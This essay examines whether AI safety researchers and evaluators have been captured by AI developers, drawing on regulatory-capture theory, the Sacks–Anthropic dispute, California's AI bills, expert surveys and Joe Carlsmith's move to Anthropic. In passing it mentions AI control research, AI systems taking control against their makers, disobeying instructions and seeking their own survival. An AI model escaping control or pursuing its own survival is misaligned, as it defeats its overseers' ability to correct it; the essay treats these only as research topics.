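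He agrees that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies. But a moderate who wants a developer to monitor its models differently has to convince people who know how the company works. If she bluffs, they will notice and think less of her. They will also find any weak step in her argument, and she will have to repair it or look for better evidence. Afterwards she can see whether the company does what she asked, so it is harder to fool her with a show of agreement.

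A campaigner gets less of this correction, because few politicians or members of the public could spot a technical mistake. She also has to win their attention before she can explain anything. Caveats may make her less persuasive, and she may have to avoid offending allies who joined her for other reasons. Shlegeris can make most of his harshest criticisms privately to the people who need to hear them. He says he expects these conversations to change his own mind too.

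Despite his contact with the companies, he thinks they are heading towards the destruction of the world through some mix of "ignorance, greed, and contemptible personal ambition", although he thinks many of their staff mean well. He hadn't settled on an overall view, and he says that better feedback doesn't show that the moderates' strategy is right. He also believes working inside a company carries "substantial risks" for a person's judgement, so his argument defends outside groups such as Redwood better than it defends a developer's own safety staff.

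A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay was titled *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, asked whether talking to the companies had worked. The reply was that AI companies were researching AI control and to some extent planning to adopt it, with Google DeepMind's safety plan as an example. This is a second case of an outside proposal reaching a developer, though a company commits to less by researching an idea than by publishing a policy.

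#### Mistakes that everyone shares

Informed listeners can correct only the mistakes they recognise. If a reviewer and a developer's engineers share a wrong assumption, the reviewer could spend years in careful discussion with them and never hear it challenged.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this kind of worry in the comments, where he said he thought moderates had come to believe whatever sounded reasonable in their social circle. He cited work from Open Philanthropy's circle, including a forecast that put human-level AI around 2050 and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 5 per cent risk from AI. Other commenters replied that he had got the forecast's date wrong and misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's estimate, and he accepted the corrections. Informed readers had caught the errors quickly, much as Shlegeris would predict, but they couldn't agree on whether the forecasts had been unreasonable at the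 time or only looked so in hindsight.

Another commenter pointed out that a physicist would have almost all the advantages on Shlegeris's list to an even greater degree. Perhaps moderates get better feedback because they choose questions that are easier to answer, whether or not those questions matter most. A developer's engineers can quickly say whether a monitoring system would work, but they can't settle in the same way whether anyone should be building the model.

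People used to technical detail may also dismiss a broad argument because one part of it is imprecise. One participant described a specialist hearing someone argue that AI far more capable than humans could cause extinction. The specialist finds a detail that isn't quite right, decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject, and goes back to narrower questions, though the flaw may not affect the conclusion. If this happens often, a reviewer who talks mainly to specialists could become very good at criticising individual tests while neglecting the larger question.

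#### The exchange about friendship

One commenter thought Shlegeris had said too little about friendliness. The commenter argued that the better you know people and the more time you spend with them, the more painful it becomes to see them as doing harm, and especially as bad people. They called this "the most fundamental force behind regulatory capture", ahead of the prospect of industry jobs, but thought that the effect probably varied from person to person and that Shlegeris might not feel it much. As a parallel, they said that Supreme Court justices appointed by Republican presidents tend to move left as they age, possibly because their friends in Washington lean left.

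The reply was that the effect is significant in general but may be smaller here, because moderates who work with AI companies mostly meet safety researchers, who are not generally doing anything bad. An outsider can like them without having to excuse much. A weaker, indirect effect was also possible in this account, since safety staff might see things less clearly because they cooperate with colleagues who make models more capable, and outsiders might then pick up the distortion from them. The first commenter conceded that this was a fair point that lessened the concern.

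The concession seems right for someone like Shlegeris, who is trying to get safety measures adopted. It helps an external evaluator less. When METR reviews a risk report, it has to find mistakes in the work of the company's safety staff, who are the people there it is easiest to like. Their good intentions don't make their argument sound. A reviewer may find it painful to tell a conscientious friend that her survey was too small, even if neither of them doubts her character.

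### What friendly overseers learn

Some scholars of regulation think close ties can serve the public. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, complains that "capture" has become a "boo-word" that ends discussion. She argues that close relationships can improve compliance, and that an industry can help its regulators avoid unintended harm. She considers it an empirical question whether a particular relationship does more good than damage.

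A firm that distrusts its overseer may also produce less information. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), Nolan McCarty, whom Kwak cites on the benefits of similar aims, models an agency that can learn about a complicated industry only by watching how a firm regulates itself. In the model, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A developer that expected an evaluator to respond to every worrying test with a demand to shut down might likewise run fewer tests, leaving both with less information.

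But McCarty's main finding, that the rules increasingly favour what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex, gives less support to close ties. The agency he describes also has legal powers that METR lacks, so a developer has less to fear from METR and may tell it things even if METR does not share the company's aims. Familiarity can also leave gaps in oversight. Kwak notes that American officials who oversaw offshore drilling concentrated on small independent companies, partly because they already knew the major ones better. BP, whose well caused the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, was one of the major companies.

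An overseer can be open to persuasion without starting on the industry's side. In *Regulatory capture and quality*, Tai (2016) models an industry that can shift an official's preferences, sometimes by producing information that also improves the rules. The industry would have less reason to produce this information if nothing could sway the official. Tai finds that the public's representatives do best with an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than they are but can be won over by useful information.

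Suppose strictness could be scored from 0 to 10, a score of 6 would suit the public best, and contact with the company softens reviewers by one point. A reviewer who starts at 6 ends up too lenient at 5. One who starts at 7 ends up at 6, and she has also learned whatever the company told her while trying to win her over. This is a reason to choose reviewers who are more worried about AI than the public is but will change their minds when the evidence is good, and to keep sceptics involved after the company starts to find them difficult.

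### Where a belief came from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. His daydream was not evidence about the molecule, but benzene does have a ring.

A safety researcher might likewise first believe that a model is safe because a friend at the company told her so. If she later runs good tests that support this belief, how she came to it no longer matters. Critics who want to show that the model is dangerous need evidence about the model, not about her friendships. Kwak expects social influence to help people adopt beliefs that already have plausible arguments behind them, so a researcher influenced by a friend will often have a good reason for her belief as well.

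The origin of a belief matters more to people who can't check whether it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature. Someone with a second thermometer can ignore the broken one, but someone without one has to fall back on whatever she thought before. Most politicians, journalists and members of the public can't check a reviewer's claim that a model is safe, so they need to know how she came to make it.

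### Five reviewers who share one source

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's safety claim is true. Five reviewers then endorse it. Each gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so each is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If they judged independently, the outsider can multiply these ratios:

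4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

The odds are now 1,024 to 1 that the claim is true, or about 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose that all five relied on the same engineer at the company, who is also right 80 per cent of the time, and added nothing of their own. Their five endorsements are really one, and the outsider should be only 80 per cent confident. She may not know which of these happened, but even a small suspicion makes a large difference:

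| Chance that all five relied on one source | How confident the outsider should be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 84.9% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

A 10 per cent suspicion that all five reviewers used the same source raises the chance that the claim is false from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The outsider doesn't need to think that anyone lied or that friendship changed anyone's mind. If she knows that all five relied on the same engineer, a sixth reviewer who did so too would tell her nothing new. A sixth who judged independently, with the same 80 per cent accuracy, would raise her confidence from 80 to about 94 per cent.

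The engineer may also be biased. If he endorses 90 per cent of true claims but also 60 per cent of false ones, his endorsement should raise the outsider's confidence in a claim only from 50 to 60 per cent. If he endorses every claim, true or false, the outsider's confidence should stay at 50 per cent. It shouldn't fall below 50, because an endorsement he would have given either way is no evidence that the claim is false, and treating it as such would be the genetic fallacy.

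Reviewers can have a good reason to share a source. Suppose each of five reviewers would be right 70 per cent of the time on her own. Each becomes more accurate by deferring to an engineer who is right 80 per cent of the time. But if all five defer to the same engineer, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, their majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. So a group of reviewers can become less useful to the public while every member is trying to be more accurate. Agreement among critics of the companies also counts for less if several of them are repeating one essay.

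Even if every researcher agrees with developers for good reasons, part of the cultural capture charge still holds. Outsiders who can't check a claim should give several endorsements from one social circle less weight than the same number from people with separate sources. How much less depends on how much the endorsers relied on one another, which outsiders can't tell from their friendships alone.

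### Keeping access and checking arguments

On the convergence view, researchers should keep their access to developers. Giving it up would make their agreement look more independent, but it would cut them off from evidence and from the people best placed to correct their mistakes. The view also implies that outsiders should judge the researchers' arguments on their merits whenever they can. When METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey was too small, readers could assess the objection without knowing whom METR's staff were friends with.

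Evaluators can make this easier by publishing their tests and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check. They can also have each reviewer write down a provisional judgement before discussing the claim with colleagues or the developer's staff. Reviewers could still change their minds, but the published review would show which of them had reached the conclusion independently and what persuaded the others. An evaluator that can't publish the evidence because it is confidential could at least say which parts came from the developer and which its own staff had tested.

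## The view that researchers help developers capture government

On this view, AI developers are capturing the government, and safety researchers help them, willingly or not. A researcher could help a developer even if she had no friends, shares or job prospects at any of them. If she tells Congress that AI might cause a catastrophe, a company can quote her when it asks for rules that suit its business.

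Developers may influence researchers, who then influence officials. Wei and colleagues call this indirect capture, and they count it as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. But a developer can also profit from advice it did nothing to influence, through a mechanism the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's example was the laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it was wrong to sell drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked the laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day each week. A politician could quote the Baptists in public and quietly accept the bootleggers' support. The two groups never had to meet, and nobody had to change the Baptists' minds.

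Yandle's account fills a gap in Stigler's theory. Voters would object to a rule whose only purpose was to enrich an industry, so the industry needs someone to supply a better reason for it. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan newsletter article from Malone News, gives the example of American meat inspection. Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to expose how Chicago's meatpackers treated their workers. Readers were more upset about the meat than about the workers, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. The large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. They fought mainly to have the Treasury pay for the inspectors, and won. Smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too.

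The public may also have got safer meat. A company can profit from a good rule, so the presence of a bootlegger doesn't prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. If the comparison is right, even an independent researcher can be useful to a developer. AI companies could quote METR's reports to Congress even if METR refused every gift from them. Checking for this kind of capture therefore requires reading the proposed rule and working out who would gain from it.

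### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answer

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups.

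Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that takes Sacks's side, explains how rules could help a large developer. An audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large one can afford it more easily. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, and the column criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for asking for audits without mentioning liability.

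Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

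Suppose that complying with such a law costs $5 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so it would pay about 0.07 per cent of that. A startup with revenue of $10 million would have to pay half of that, but it is exempt. A company just above the threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue. The exemption answers most of the complaint about startups, though a medium-sized rival could still be at a disadvantage.

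Townhall says Meta has the most to lose because it releases open models, which other people can download and run. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so the cost of audits can't be the reason. A rule that made it harder to release open models would be a much better example of what Sacks fears.

In September 2026 Sacks extended his charge to METR. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress in AI and proposed that outside evaluators such as METR get desks inside the developers. In his reply, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This description has some basis, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports METR, directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

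But Townhall also treats attacks on Anthropic as part of the scheme. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", the first three accounts to spread his message belonged to people who run groups with money from the same fund. Townhall infers that Anthropic's owners are paying for a campaign to regulate Anthropic. They may be, but if both praise and attacks count as evidence, the charge is as hard to disprove as Elmore's charge against people who doubt a pause.

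Sacks has interests of his own, which are a reason to check his argument. The Croatian news report *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* (tportal) relays criticism that his venture capital firm had invested in an AI startup that makes tools for government contractors.

### The charge that industry weakens the rules

Other critics think developers mainly want weak rules, or the right to write their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, go further, arguing for an openly anti-capitalist approach to AI policy.

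*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for this view. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They used these discussions and research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries to compile a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, breaking existing laws, funding research and exaggerating what a technology can do.

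The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection the experts had made, and 75 from Reuters' coverage of the periods around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences. They agreed on 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round the law. Sixteen articles included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 included a complaint about red tape.

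These counts depend a good deal on who read the articles and who chose them. Before their discussions, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of their mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. For instance, a company that ignores copyright law may not have influenced the people who made or enforce it.

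Birhane and colleagues mention AI safety research only in passing, as one of the fields that companies can influence through funding. Their study supports the claim that developers try to weaken regulation, but it offers little evidence that safety researchers help them do so.

Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest how researchers might unintentionally help developers capture government. One expert thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. ARC Evals had developed the idea behind that policy. Legislators who use the policy as a model start from something a developer has already agreed to do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed.

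Such a law can still be worth having. Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because it was only company policy, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine developers that break their published commitments. But a legislature that only writes existing practice into law may never ask whether the practice was strict enough.

### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They asked what AI regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted and how it tried to get it. They also showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

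The experts gave 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This range of goals makes capture hard to diagnose, because one expert may see capture in a rule that another thinks the public needs.

Most of them feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. They worried, for example, that companies would win exemptions or shift legal duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Some feared that regulation would pursue one goal and neglect others. A few worried about enforcement. One recalled that Facebook had enabled housing advertisements that targeted people by race, and said that officials had lacked the understanding and staff to apply long-standing rules to technology companies.

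Only three interviewees discussed the danger Sacks describes, that companies will use rules to hold back competitors. One said that regulation was hardly a barrier to entry when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another dismissed the idea because developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, though they since have. But a former congressional staffer thought that a large company might want its own practices written into law so that rivals would have to pay for them too.

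The channels that experts named most often were:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would help China win an AI arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that can't afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
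| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Appealing to officials who want to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

These figures measure expert opinion rather than capture itself. They count the interviews in which experts raised a channel as important, so a channel that is easy to notice could score higher than one that does more damage.

Academic capture most closely resembles the charge against safety researchers. One interviewee said that companies don't need to pay anyone to change their views, because they can support people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs". A company might do this by endowing a professorship or inviting someone onto an advisory board. A researcher supported this way would be as sincere as Yandle's Baptists, but would have more money and a larger audience than colleagues who disagreed with the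 company. Another expert worried about private auditors of AI systems, who often speak at the same events as people from the industry.

None of the experts thought that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says bank regulators did with banks. They thought appeals to group identity worked mainly through party loyalty. Many also thought cultural capture was largely impossible to fix with targeted measures. Wei and colleagues repeat Kwak's suggestion of varied recruitment and also suggest changing agency culture and making officials aware of the problem, but they list no tested remedy for capture through group identity.

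They also complained that most people who write about AI mention capture only in passing. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has since devoted an article to the subject, *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), in the journal *AI and Society*.

### Staff who move between developers and government

Governments need people who understand AI models, and many of those people have worked for developers. Paul Christiano, for example, went from OpenAI to his own nonprofit and then to the US government's AI institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she became its chief technology officer.

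People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, now works for Anthropic. In a hostile opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) names her along with Tarun Chhabra, a former White House national security official. Anthropic has also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will be its first chief global affairs officer. In 2025 he helped lead the expert group whose report informed SB 53. Amodei answers such criticism by saying that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chooses them for their competence.

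The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such moves already mattered. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible specialists had ties to the industry or wanted to work there after leaving government. In the 100 articles they studied, Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of officials moving to or from industry, six in the United States and three in Britain. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

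The remaining case is Cédric O, a former French minister who had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His change of position is better evidence of capture than a list of job titles, although he may have come to believe that the rules would harm European companies.

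A similar case about the government institutes would require evidence that their tests or advice became gentler after people arrived from developers, or before officials left to join one. Hiring from developers could also make the institutes stricter, since a former employee may know which of a company's assurances to distrust.

### What developers have lobbied for

If safety researchers were helping developers capture government, developers should usually back the rules the researchers ask for, but in 2024 most of them didn't. Safety advocates supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although some employees of AI developers signed a letter supporting it. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious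 Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei as judging that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

The companies were friendlier to SB 53, which was less demanding. Anthropic endorsed it before it became law, and Amodei told KQED in *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the earlier bill's precise tests would soon have become outdated. OpenAI and Meta welcomed SB 53 after the governor signed it. Anthropic also opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed political groups that promote industry-friendly policies.

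This record fits neither camp's view well. Sacks's account doesn't explain why most of the leading developers fought SB 1047, a bill that should have burdened their smaller rivals. Critics who think the industry wants weak rules can easily explain the developers' opposition, but safety advocates opposed the developers in that fight.

Developers have since asked for more regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei still rejects a full pause. Some safety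 experts called the plan too weak, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

A bootlegger might behave like this, adopting the Baptists' cause and then softening the details, but so might a company that had become more worried about its own models. The individual proposals are more informative than the general support for regulation. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading developers most, because companies without a powerful new model have nothing to delay and could use the time to catch up. Government power to block models could favour Anthropic if officials applied it more strictly to open models than to closed ones. Before relying on researchers whom a developer quotes, a legislator could ask whether they support the exact rule the developer wants and what they would change.

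## How similar the views are, and whether they came before the ties

If capture explains the researchers' views, meaning that friendships, status or shares changed their minds, those views should have moved towards the developers' after the ties formed. Under convergence, people who already held certain views chose to work near developers or founded the companies themselves, so the views should have come first. The order matters only for beliefs that researchers and developers share, and they may share fewer than their critics assume.

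### What interviews and surveys have found

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about what they expected from AI and what their field should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main danger is an AI system taking control against its makers' wishes, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seven people accepted some version of the takeover scenario and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's language models, and four thought it would be quite different.

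They also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some blamed it for encouraging a race by supporting the leading developers, while others blamed it for campaigning for an unhelpful pause. They also mentioned insularity and a lack of independent thought. The sample left out people at both extremes. Everyone in it already took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and nobody was available from Yudkowsky's institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field.

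*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

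| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

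Safety researchers and industry staff differed by two points, or about 1.7 standard deviations, on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers have absorbed the outlook of the AI industry as a whole. But "industry" here includes any engineer or researcher in a company, and staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may think quite differently from the rest.

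The sample of safety researchers was also tiny. Probably only seven of them answered these questions, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from one fellowship in Cambridge. A two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance even in a sample this small, but seven people can't represent safety researchers in general.

The experts who worried least also knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. He may be right that understanding the arguments makes people worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them.

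*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar point about surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI, using an analogy with the philosophy of religion. Most specialists in that field believe in God, but this doesn't show that most philosophers do, because believers are more likely to choose the field.

#### Forecasts and the question of a pause

Developers' staff are easier to find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 27 people at companies that build or use leading models, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists and 38 people with a record of accurate prediction. Every group thought that rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, was the least likely of three scenarios.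 If it did happen, the median AI expert expected the American economy to be growing by 5.3 per cent a year by 2050, while the median economist expected 3.5 per cent.

Differences within each group were larger than those between groups. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of slow progress between 16.5 and 60 per cent. Karger and colleagues combined company staff with policy researchers in most of their results, so those figures can't show how far the two groups agree. Open Philanthropy also funded the study.

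The companies' leaders hold less typical views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Many prominent safety researchers hold views closer to the leaders'. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), 59 invitees estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that can do more than 90 per cent of jobs. Their median date was 2033. In Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Karger and colleagues cite, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047.

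Some of that 14-year gap comes from the different definitions, and some from Grace and colleagues having asked more than two years earlier. Even so, belief in an early date is probably what most clearly separates safety researchers and company leaders from the rest of the profession, though the rest of the profession may be wrong.

The summit's guests agreed much less about the danger. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. One critic complained online that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, given them memos promoting some of those ideas and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got most attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. If the guests did already share a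 set of ideas, the wide range of their estimates is more surprising.

The researchers seem inclined to disagree with developers about a pause, which would cost developers more than almost any other policy. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. "Slowing" is vague enough to include what Amodei asked for in September 2026, so some of that two-thirds may agree with him.

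Most researchers in that survey didn't think that safety research and making models more capable were incompatible, but they expected their colleagues to think they were. A researcher who adjusted her opinions to fit in would therefore have become harsher on developers than her colleagues were. That doesn't fit Elmore's charge that researchers keep quiet to stay in favour with the companies, although a researcher can fear a developer's disapproval and still misjudge her colleagues.

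### How people come to share these views

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", meaning the shared values and habits by which it produces what it counts as knowledge. They examined how this happens in web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

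They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and picks a career to reduce the risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Her beliefs came before her job, so her salary can't have caused them. But she joined the community before she formed those beliefs or took the job, and many of her colleagues may have come from it too.

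The example shows that dates are of limited use. Having held her views before joining a developer gives a researcher a good answer to the charge that its money changed her mind, but a weaker one to Kwak's theory, because the friendships and admiration may have begun before the job.

Money did help the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants to many of its organisations and projects. The fund collapsed along with his company in less than a year, but the community carried on with much the same ideas. Its members evidently didn't hold those ideas only to get the fund's grants, though other donors with similar views were still funding the community.

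Researchers in "AI ethics", who focus on the harm AI systems already do, mostly work outside this community, and people often present the two groups as opponents. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study the ethics researchers in depth, so they can't say how many of them the safety community turned away and how many never wanted to join. Someone who responded to the summit figures pointed out that people who worry about present harms and doubt that AGI is close often call themselves AI ethicists, so a survey of "safety researchers" would miss many of them.

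University researchers are also less involved than they might be. Transformer suggests that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by developing their ideas outside it, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. People in the field can therefore seriously disagree about AI takeover or timelines while rarely hearing from those who would prioritize other questions. This benefits developers only if the people left out would have demanded more of them, which is plausible for harms that their products already cause.

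### People who worried first and founded companies later

People who already feared AI helped to found several of its developers. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others wrote an influential paper on AI safety problems in 2016, five years before Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic.

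Amodei's original concern can't have come from owning Anthropic shares, because the company didn't exist yet. The influence of friendships is harder to rule out. Amodei and Christiano were colleagues before Amodei ran a developer and Christiano founded an evaluator, so their views and their relationship developed together.

The critics' main complaint is about a different belief, that a company which fears AI should build it anyway. They say safety researchers sped up the AI development they feared by acting on this belief or encouraging others to. Altman gave the critics some support in 2023, when he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In these cases, the safety community influenced the developers, which is the reverse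 of capture.

Helping a company to start, or telling friends to work there, could still have biased people later. Even without further contact with its staff, they would find it uncomfortable to conclude that the company has made the world more dangerous. Defenders can answer that others would have built powerful AI a little later with less care. Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic, so any estimate of how much the safety community sped up AI development is a guess.

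### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith is an unusually good case for checking whether views came before ties, because he published so much before he joined a developer. He started full-time at Open Philanthropy in early 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its grants, especially about AI. In 2021 he estimated a 5 per cent chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised that to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave.

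When he announced the move, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He thought that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try yet. He also thought he was substantially more worried than the typical person at Anthropic about AI escaping human control, and that he might push harder for regulation. His estimate of the danger had therefore risen before the move, and he didn't lower it when he took the job.

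He said he went partly because he thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work on Claude's character. After years of writing about developers from a distance, he also wanted to see how they worked and to be near the people most likely to put safety methods into practice. He described an objection to his own job, which is that better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions.

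Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A job there could easily influence this opinion, and it is much harder to tell when he formed it than when he formed his view of the risk. He published it in the post that announced the job, ten months after Karnofsky, his former colleague, had joined the company. He may have gone because he approved of Anthropic, or come to approve of it as he got used to the idea of going. He did say he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because its attitudes were closer to his own, which is consistent with the first explanation.

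He knew that working at the company might change his views. He called the company a possible echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. But he wouldn't rule out moving towards his new colleagues' views, because they might be right. He also accepted that having so many safety researchers at one company could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise it, and that he was adding to the problem.

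His agreement with Anthropic requires him to get approval before publishing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, but keeps the communications staff informed. If he criticises the company less, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether he has changed his mind, is being tactful or is busy.

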